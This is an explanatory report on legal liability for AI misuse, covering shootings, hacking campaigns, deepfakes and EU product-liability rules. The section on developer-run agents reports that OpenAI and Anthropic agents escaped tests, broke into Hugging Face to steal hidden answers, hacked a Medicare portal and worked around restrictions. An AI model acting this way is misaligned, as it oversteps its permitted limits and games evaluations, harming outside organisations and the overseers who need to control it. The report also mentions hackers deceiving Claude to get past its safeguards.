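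ChatGPT's replies may therefore matter more than OpenAI's failure to call the police. If ChatGPT taught Van Rootselaar to evade its safeguards and helped her with weapons, OpenAI did more than fail to act, and the plaintiffs don't need to prove a special relationship. Corley has called the replies "a central issue", though only while deciding what to make public. The replies also give the private plaintiffs in Florida their best argument, because the case for a special relationship is weak there.

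A suit filed against Google in March 2026 takes this argument further, alleging that the Gemini chatbot pushed a Florida man, who later killed himself, to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If the allegation is true, the chatbot supplied the plan itself, and it would be odd to describe the case as a failure to report a customer.

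Both shootings raise the difficult question of when a company can be said to know something. Van Rootselaar's second account seems to have contained much stronger warning signs than her first, but OpenAI says it found information tied to that account only after the police had named her. The conversations were on its servers and its model had replied to them, yet perhaps no employee had read them. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and courts will probably look for a person who had it. A negligence claim depends on what OpenAI should have discovered, which is easier for the plaintiffs to argue, especially because OpenAI had already banned her once.

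They must also prove that a warning would have prevented the attack. A report in June 2025 would have reached the police eight months before it. The police might have visited her home or looked for weapons, but they might also have found no grounds to act. A report about the final conversation might have come too late.

### The cost of reporting too much

A duty to report would be more burdensome than it sounds, because it would cover everyone who writes something frightening to a chatbot. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes a conflict between reporting threats and protecting users' confidentiality. Accuracy would be a problem even without privacy concerns, because so few users are planning an attack that many reports would be false alarms.

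Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a shooting. A filter catches 45 of them and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the other users. That would produce about 5,000 false alarms, so if the company reported every flagged user to the police, fewer than one report in 100 would concern a real attacker. The others would concern novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts, and police would send armed officers to some of their homes.

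Human review considerably reduces the number of false alarms. By the time OpenAI decided not to call the police about Van Rootselaar, software had flagged her account and people had read it and banned her. If Stacey's complaint is right, specialists had also recommended a referral. Avoiding thousands of false alarms is a good reason not to report every flag automatically, but it hardly justifies overruling specialists about one account.

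To set a sensible threshold, regulators would need to know how many accounts a company flags for violence, how many it refers to the police and how many of those referrals prove justified. The 1,800 refusals and 500 recommendations OpenAI has disclosed in court concern only one user.

A duty that begins only when an employee recognises a serious threat would limit the intrusion on privacy. But, like the knowledge standard in the Rytr case, it could discourage companies from monitoring their users. Requiring companies to look for threats would remove that incentive, but it would also lead to much wider surveillance of private conversations.

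US privacy law doesn't necessarily prevent a provider from warning police. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act when it tried to seal the logs, but Corley found that the company had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act does apply, it lets a provider tell American authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The exception doesn't require a report, and it doesn't clearly cover a report to police in Canada.

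People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made a similar objection, arguing that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in 2014, when he compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of potential violence had increased homicides by about 5%. This is only one estimate, and it concerns therapists, who are a much better source of help than chatbots. But users can leave a chatbot far more easily than patients can leave a therapist, and Van Rootselaar allegedly said she would leave. If a user moves to an open model on their own computer, no company can see their conversations.

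### New referral rules and Florida's proposed law

OpenAI told Canadian officials in a letter that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, planned direct contact with Canadian authorities, and was improving its detection of banned users who return. Better detection addresses the clearest failure at Tumbler Ridge, because a ban achieves little if the user can open another account.

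More flexible criteria should catch some cases that the old threshold missed. Requiring a threat to be both credible and imminent probably excluded most attackers in the early months of planning, when the police have the most time to intervene. But flexible criteria can also leave people outside OpenAI unable to tell when it will report someone, and the company could tighten the criteria again if no law prevents it.

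Florida Attorney General Uthmeier is pushing for legislation against companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity". Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the legislation would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, in which an outsider checks a company's conduct over time. The payments would help victims who can't establish that the company owed them a duty. The monitor might help protect future victims, because it could examine how a company handles warnings before anyone is hurt.

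The law's effect would depend largely on what counts as participating. If any answer that a criminal later finds useful counts, the law would come close to strict liability and create the same pressure to refuse innocent questions. If someone at the company must have known of the crime, the law would add little to the existing rules on aiding and abetting. A workable version would probably cover a company that had specific signs of danger and let the chatbot keep helping, which is roughly what the families in Tumbler Ridge say happened.

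## Who answers when AI is used to hack?

When someone uses an AI model to hack, the hacker can face legal action, and the model's provider usually closes the hacker's account. No authority appears to have penalised a model developer for hacking by its customers. In 2026, however, AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser) entered other organisations' computers while being run by OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, in tests or internal use, rather than by customers. California has sued OpenAI and the European Commission is preparing to investigate both companies, but by early December no authority had announced a fine or a criminal charge.

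### A spy campaign and an extortionist

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Two months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by misleading it about who they were and what the work was for.

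Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached. It banned the accounts it found, told the affected organisations and gave information to the authorities. No public charges appear to have followed. A congressional committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify but didn't accuse the company of breaking the law.

An extortion case from the same summer ended similarly. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude analysed the victims' finances to help set the demands. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with the authorities, but did not name the criminal or the victims.

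When the police can find the user, prosecutors can charge them under existing law. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for making a computer virus with the help of generative AI, under a law that applies whether or not AI is used.

A victim of the extortionist might still be able to argue that Anthropic was negligent. The extortionist attacked seventeen organisations before Anthropic closed the account, and a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have noticed sooner. But negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and a victim would need Anthropic's internal records to show when the warning signs appeared. Anthropic is even less likely to be criminally liable for helping the hackers, since it had built safeguards to stop them.

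### Microsoft sues Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of misusing its AI services. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

These people hacked to get access to AI rather than using AI to hack. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they collected login credentials that its customers had left exposed online and used them to get into the customers' accounts with AI services. They then altered what the services would produce and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

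Microsoft relied partly on the main US anti-hacking statute, which fits this conduct well because the group knew the accounts belonged to other people. The court also let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said it had identified two more members, in Illinois and Florida, but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing referrals to police in several countries, but no conviction appears to have followed.

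The suit mainly targeted the people who built and sold the tools, rather than everyone who used them. That was sensible, because one reseller may supply many users. It was also a much easier case than the FTC's against Rytr, because a tool made to exploit stolen accounts and evade safeguards has no legitimate use to weigh against the harm.

Microsoft was a victim here as well as a provider. Its customers were victims too, although some had been careless with their credentials. No authority appears to have asked whether Microsoft should have spotted the stolen accounts earlier.

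### What a ban can and can't do

AI companies do most of the policing of AI misuse themselves. Software scores requests for signs of misuse and flags suspicious accounts. Investigators then look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or internet addresses, and close accounts that seem to belong to the same group. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

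Companies also share **indicators**, the traces an attacker leaves, such as internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files. A hospital, for example, can search its own logs for them. Sharing indicators makes a ban more useful, because a ban alone protects only the company's own service. The attacker can still open another account, steal one (as Storm-2139 did) or run an open model that no company can switch off.

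Outsiders can check some of this. A security firm that receives an indicator can see whether it matches attacks on its own clients, and a victim can confirm that a break-in happened. But only the AI company has the prompts and account records, so outsiders have to trust it on who the attackers were and how much of the work the model did. Anthropic's espionage report contained no indicators, and several security researchers criticised it for that. A company may have good reasons to share such details privately, but then readers can't check a figure like 80% to 90%.

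Outsiders also can't see the cases a company missed. A company that reports 40 networks might have excellent detection, or it might have caught only a tiny fraction of the misuse. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how long each group had been active before the ban, how many came back, and how many innocent customers lost their accounts.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. A report on a foreign spy ring shows a company catching wrongdoers, even if it must also make the awkward admission that its own product did most of the spying. The incidents of 2026 did not let companies present themselves this way.

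### When the agent belongs to the developer

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, without the filters that normally block high-risk requests, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The test was supposed to stay offline. But The Next Web reported at the time that the agents used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's hidden answers.

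Hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

An earlier breach in Australia took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one public agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

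Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and that the system had not been "in any way compromised". The second statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report to the agency that its model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

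Anthropic had similar incidents. During tests in the summer, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

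These cases are closer to malfunctions than to the kind of misuse committed by the spies and the extortionist, because nobody at either company seems to have been trying to harm the organisations affected. However, OpenAI had asked the Hugging Face agents to hack, although it hadn't meant them to do it where they did.

OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, but it suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not a freak accident.

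### Eighty-three days to send an email

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.

The size of the review may excuse the first delay. It doesn't explain the second, when OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

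OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address the agency uses for tip-offs from the public. The agency didn't notice it until the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Australia caused some of the delay, but 83 of the roughly 92 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything.

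Anthropic was also slow, taking two months to detect and report a false tip that its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Data breach laws don't handle such delays well. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to tell the people affected, and are written as if the intruder will stay silent. Here the intruder was a large company that knew about the break-in before the victim did. Australia now plans to penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

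### What the authorities have done

| Who acted | What they did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Sent both companies formal requests for information | Assessing the replies; investigations could open in December or January |
| Australian government | Set up a taskforce and a rapid review | Accepted all 18 recommendations; no charges announced |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November | Case pending |
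| A coalition of 15 states | Told OpenAI to preserve its records | No penalty announced |
| FTC | Issued subpoenas to both companies in October | Under investigation |
| LASST, a legal nonprofit | Sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime law | Case pending; OpenAI says it has no merit |

The coalition's demand that OpenAI preserve records may prove more useful than it looks, because any of these cases that reach trial will depend heavily on what employees knew and when. The demand covers OpenAI's internal communications about the attack and its earlier intrusions, as well as any incident in which a model left notes for future versions of itself, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. A company that destroys such records after a warning is in serious trouble.

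California's lawsuit calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance and accuses the company of unfair competition, partly because it had told the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack. The state wants an injunction, the profits OpenAI made from the alleged wrongdoing and $2,500 for each violation. As in Virginia's case against xAI, the total will depend on what counts as a violation.

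In its complaint, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models could hack and tested them in a flawed environment. It also accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. That may be unfair, but it is a weak legal defence, because American courts have long held that a company can be careless even if the rest of its industry behaves the same way.

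### Does a test stop being a test when it escapes?

The European Commission has been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic since July. The companies gave it documents voluntarily, but its AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

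The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts the "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market. Some exemption makes sense, because a company couldn't develop a model if it first had to meet every rule for a finished product. Several lawyers argue that this one covers the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests.

There are at least three answers to that argument. One is that the Act's exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But OpenAI had meant to test its agents offline, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

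The Commission has suggested another, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. This is a stretch for an experimental model in a sealed test, but more plausible for a model that employees use in their daily work. Anthropic's October disclosure covered both internal use and evaluations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the Commission's plan to decide case by case doesn't provide enough legal certainty.

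A third answer depends on which model was involved. The Next Web names GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, as one of two models in the Hugging Face attack. If Sol was already on sale, an exemption for unreleased models shouldn't cover it. But MLex describes the models as unreleased and California refers to "experimental versions", so OpenAI could say that it tested a different version from the one it sold.

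The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit organisations in the EU. One OpenAI incident involved a German website. If the exemption covers even that incident, the Act would not apply to a developer while its models have the fewest safeguards.

### Who intended the break-in?

Computer-crime laws were written for people who enter a system knowing they have no right to. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". California's law requires a person to act "knowingly and without permission". The offence in Australia's criminal code that seems closest to the Medicare breach requires that a person intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised.

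An autonomous agent can commit the act of hacking without the people who started it having a guilty mind. The agent chose the target and gained access, but the employees who started it may not have known that it had any contact with Medicare.

The nearest precedent is probably the case of Robert Morris, an American student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread through the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. Morris said he hadn't meant to cause damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had designed the program to get into other people's computers.

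OpenAI's staff also intended their agents to break into computers, but only inside the test. A prosecutor who relied on the Morris case would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI knew the agents had got out and let them continue. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of this. The difference matters because a company that merely missed the signs would have been careless but would not have known about them.

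LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

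That law prevents OpenAI from treating the agents as a separate party, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST may also struggle to show that it is the right plaintiff, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST.

Authorisation raises separate problems. A person usually understands that a login page is there to keep strangers out, but an agent may treat it as one more obstacle to finishing its task. The Medicare agent needed no password because it sent its instructions through an interface that anyone could use, though the agency plainly hadn't agreed to let visitors control its server. Claude's tip in Philadelphia involved no break-in, since the police had invited the public to fill in the form, but the tip was false.

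The federal statute lets victims claim compensation for some intrusions, but it also rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A company whose carelessness let its agent escape could try to use that exclusion, though the same carelessness might support an ordinary negligence claim.

Each time a company loses control of its agents, it becomes harder for the company to claim it didn't know this could happen. After 80 such incidents, it knows that it can happen again, and a prosecutor could call it reckless to run the same test in the same way. But recklessness is not enough for many hacking offences, which require intent at least for the access itself.

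Australia's review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop the AI models they develop from causing harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who wanted the break-in, and the dispute would instead be about whether the company's precautions were good enough. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". In the US, several senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

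A new Australian offence would almost certainly not apply to what OpenAI's agent did in June. Several Australian experts have called for a prosecution under existing law. On 10 November a reporter asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly.

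## Where in the supply chain has responsibility landed?

So far, penalties have landed mainly on users, small deployers and one telephone carrier. The large model developers face most of the open lawsuits, but none appears to have paid a publicly disclosed penalty over a customer's misuse of its model.

In the table, "untouched" means nobody appears to have taken legal action against that party in that case. A dash means the case involved no separate party of that kind.

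| Case | User | Deployer | Model developer | Platform | Carrier or host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Kramer: fined $6 million (unpaid); charged and acquitted; lost a civil suit | ElevenLabs: untouched | Same company | – | Lingo: settled for $1 million. Voice Broadcasting and Life: settled a civil suit |
| Rytr's review tool | Untouched | Rytr: settled without paying; order later cancelled | Untouched | Untouched | – |
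| Nudify sites | Untouched | Briver: settled for $100,000. Itai Tech: fined £55,000. Others: sued | Untouched | Apple and Meta: acted voluntarily | Untouched |
| Grok's images | One man: charged, and sued by xAI | xAI: under a Dutch injunction; sued | Same company | X: under the same injunction; sued | Untouched |
| Character.AI suicides | Victims | Character Technologies: settled with families; sued by Kentucky | Google, as alleged supplier: settled | – | – |
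| ChatGPT suicides | Victims | OpenAI: sued | Same company | – | – |
| Florida State University shooting | Ikner: charged | OpenAI: sued; under criminal investigation | Same company | – | – |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Died | OpenAI: sued | Same company | – | – |
| Hacking with Claude | Banned; no known charges | Anthropic: acted voluntarily | Same company | – | – |
| Storm-2139 | Sued by Microsoft | Microsoft: acted voluntarily | Untouched | – | Website seized |
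| Escaped AI agents | – | OpenAI: sued. Anthropic: subpoenaed | Same companies | – | – |
| Anderegg's images | Charged | – | Untouched | Instagram: reported him | – |

Lingo made no AI, but its $1 million is the most that any company in the table has publicly agreed to pay. The FCC fined Kramer more, but he has refused to pay. The terms of the Character.AI settlement are secret, so it may exceed both.

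Almost all the allegations against the large developers are still unproven. That may be partly because the suits are more recent. The robocall dates from January 2024, while most of the suits against OpenAI and xAI began after August 2025. The Dutch injunction already binds xAI, but nobody appears to have collected a penalty under it.

In most of the pending cases, the same company developed and deployed the model. A judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT would therefore do little to clarify whether a developer is liable when it only supplies the model for someone else's app. Google is the only such supplier in the table to be sued, and it settled before a court decided whether it was liable.

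### Why these parties?

Authorities may pursue whoever already has a specific legal duty. This fits the completed penalties well. Lingo had a duty to label calls correctly, Itai Tech had to check ages, and Kramer had broken a rule about caller ID. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading Grok's images but not xAI for making them, because the duties in the Online Safety Act apply to platforms. The FTC's order against Rytr, which relied instead on a general ban on unfair practices, lasted a year.

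The Dutch injunction fits this pattern less well, since data-protection law applies to almost every company. A specific duty also doesn't predict who gets sued. The families suing OpenAI rely on general negligence and product liability law, which is one reason their cases are slow.

San Francisco did best against nudify operators it could find and serve, but being easy to find hasn't been enough to attract a penalty. The FCC knew about ElevenLabs and the magician by the end of February 2024 and took no action against either.

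A more ambitious explanation is that responsibility falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. The **cheapest cost avoider** is the party that can reduce that sum the most.

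Suppose, with invented figures, that voice-cloning scams cost a town's families $1 million a year:

- The app's maker could add a warning for $10,000, which would prevent 2% of the losses. The total cost would be $990,000.
- The families could all agree on passwords for emergency calls. This would prevent every loss but cost $700,000 in time and trouble, so the total would be $700,000.
- The bank could hold suspicious transfers for $200,000 and prevent 80% of the losses. The total would be $400,000.

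The bank is the cheapest cost avoider, even though the warning costs far less. The bank has done nothing wrong, but on Calabresi's view the reason to make it pay is that it will then hold the transfers.

In the Biden robocall, the cheapest cost avoider was probably Voice Broadcasting, the company that ran the calling campaign. It had the recording and the number that Kramer wanted to display. Calling that number would have reached Kathy Sullivan, who would have exposed the hoax. Lingo was further removed from Kramer, because its customer was Life. ElevenLabs could have blocked clones of Biden's voice, but Kramer could then have hired an impressionist instead. The FCC nevertheless collected money from Lingo and did not pursue Voice Broadcasting, as the theory about specific duties would predict.

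Courts and states have pursued xAI over Grok's undressed images of real women. Calabresi's test also picks out xAI, as the party that could most easily prevent the harm. The women could have protected themselves only by removing every photo of themselves from the internet, and X could only delete images after people had seen them. xAI could make Grok refuse to undress real people. That would also block some harmless requests, such as a woman editing her own holiday photo, but this seems a small loss compared with the harm.

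The test therefore fits some of the cases, but it is a better guide to where liability should fall than to where it has fallen. It also doesn't support a rule that the same party should always pay. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that current US law doesn't clearly blame the company that built a model rather than the business that used it.

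### When nobody can switch the model off

A company can't withdraw copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded, so after publication the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, is likely to be someone else.

*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), an appeals court opinion, sets out the government's allegations against Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin. He allegedly installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. In October 2023, Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that an Instagram account had sent such material to a minor, and investigators linked the account to Anderegg. The sender had explained in his messages how he made the pictures.

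US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. So Meta had a specific duty, as Lingo did, and Meta fulfilled it. If Anderegg had never sent the images to anyone, probably no company would have known about them.

Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16. When it announced the arrest, the Justice Department said it would pursue people who produce and distribute such material "no matter how that material was created".

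The possession charge failed. The trial judge dismissed it, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Both courts had to apply three Supreme Court decisions:

- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the right to possess obscene material in one's own home.
- *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) makes an exception for sexual images of real children.
- *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) rejected the government's arguments for treating images of virtual children in the same way.

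The government conceded that Anderegg's images didn't show any actual child, so the 1990 exception couldn't apply. Judge Lee wrote that the court had "some concerns" about these distinctions now that generated images can be almost indistinguishable from photographs, but that only the Supreme Court could change them. A concurring judge said that further guidance from the Supreme Court would help (Mealey's, *7th Circuit*, 2026). *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

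PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* explains that the ruling protects only possession at home of images that don't depict a particular child. Anderegg can still go to trial on the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

Nobody appears to have taken legal action against Stable Diffusion's developers over these images. Stability AI, one of the developers, said after the man's arrest that he had used an earlier version. Later versions, even if safer, could not change the copy on his laptop.

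No developer appears to have faced a penalty or lawsuit over what someone else did with openly published weights. Some of the companies in the table, including OpenAI, have published open models too, but the claims against them concern services they run themselves. Developers of open models may still be liable. A victim could argue that a developer was careless to train a model on both pornography and photos of children and then publish it, when it could have filtered out one or the other. The developer would reply that the user had modified the model and committed a crime with it. No court seems to have ruled on these arguments.

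### Passing the cost on by contract

A company that has to compensate a victim may not bear the final cost, because a contract may require someone else to reimburse it.

Terms of use let a provider forbid misuse, close accounts and limit what it owes its own customers. But they can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to them, such as the women in Grok's pictures or the families in Tumbler Ridge.

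Businesses also use indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages if a certain kind of claim arises. Large model developers commonly promise to defend their business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. For misuse, the deployer usually agrees to cover the developer against claims arising from the deployer's own app or from a breach of the developer's usage rules.

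Having to indemnify the developer can give a deployer a good reason to watch its users, but the indemnity protects the developer only up to the amount the deployer can pay. If the company behind a small companion app owes its developer $5 million and has $50,000 in the bank, the developer will bear nearly all of the loss. If the victim sues only the app company, the victim will bear nearly all of it instead.

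Contracts can also move losses away from the party best placed to prevent them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A large corporate client might accept that risk for a lower price and check the agent's work. A consumer can't negotiate the terms and usually can't inspect the agent.

### Insurers step back

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from liability policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. These can apply to bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation.

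Insurers understandably worry about losses that happen at the same time. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for, but a flaw in one popular model could produce claims against thousands of its deployers in the same week.

The exclusions are optional, so they don't show that AI risks are uninsurable. Some specialist insurers have started selling cover for AI errors, and an insurer can offer a lower premium to a company with better safeguards. Liability policies generally don't cover intentional wrongdoing, so insurance was never likely to pay for someone like Kramer. It could still matter a great deal to a company accused of carelessly supplying the tool.

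A deployer without insurance has more to lose from a lawsuit and so more reason to be careful, but it may also go bankrupt before it pays the victim. A small deployer is especially exposed if it has indemnified its developer and then finds that its own insurance policy excludes AI.

### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, some victims in the EU will be able to claim against AI companies without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to software, including AI systems, whether installed or used through the cloud. This largely settles for the EU whether an AI system is a product, a question that still divides American courts.

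Suppose a companion app runs on another company's model, and the app's chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to harm himself. He needs medical treatment, and his parents sue on his behalf.

The family can sue both the app's maker, as manufacturer of the product, and the model's developer, as manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the app defective, each company is liable for the full damage, and the boy can collect from either. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the app's maker gave the developer, such as to keep users talking regardless of the consequences. If both companies are outside the EU, the family can also claim against an importer or authorised representative inside it.

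Plaintiffs who present enough facts to make their claim plausible can also ask for evidence. The court must then order the companies to disclose relevant material, which might include safety tests or records of earlier complaints, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also tell the companies to present the evidence in a form that people can understand. This will be a considerable change in countries where plaintiffs normally get few internal documents.

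The family still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

- **A defect**, if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Causation**, if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
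- **Either or both**, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The companies can rebut each presumption. The family can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works, which is sensible because the developer may not fully understand the model either.

Under these rules, a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some foreseeable misuse, especially by children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company can reduce what it owes the victim only if the victim was at fault, not because a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw, contributed to the harm. Contracts can't limit the victim's rights, so terms of use would offer the two companies little protection, though the companies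 could still divide the cost between themselves.

A crime committed with a product doesn't prove that the product was defective. A court would still ask what safety the public is entitled to expect. People don't expect a kitchen knife to prevent stabbings, but they may well expect a chatbot to refuse to help a child self-harm.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive would have done little for most of the victims in the table, even if it had applied to them. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy. A shopper misled by a fake review would get nothing, and neither would a grandmother who sent money to a scammer. A woman undressed in an image made by Grok would need to show that the image had damaged her health. Hugging Face couldn't claim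 because only individuals can claim under the directive.

Companies will probably also argue early on that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though a reader suffered a skin reaction after following its column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But a chatbot isn't much like a newspaper, because its software composes each answer for one person. The directive also makes manufacturers liable for a product's unexpected behaviour if they designed the product to be able to develop it.

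The directive is also less strict about open models. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the victim can claim against that company but not against the original developer. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that releases a model for free to attract customers to its other services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a business offering a free tool on its website probably wouldn't qualify, but isn't certain. Many open-weight models also come with restrictions on use, so they may not count as open-source software.

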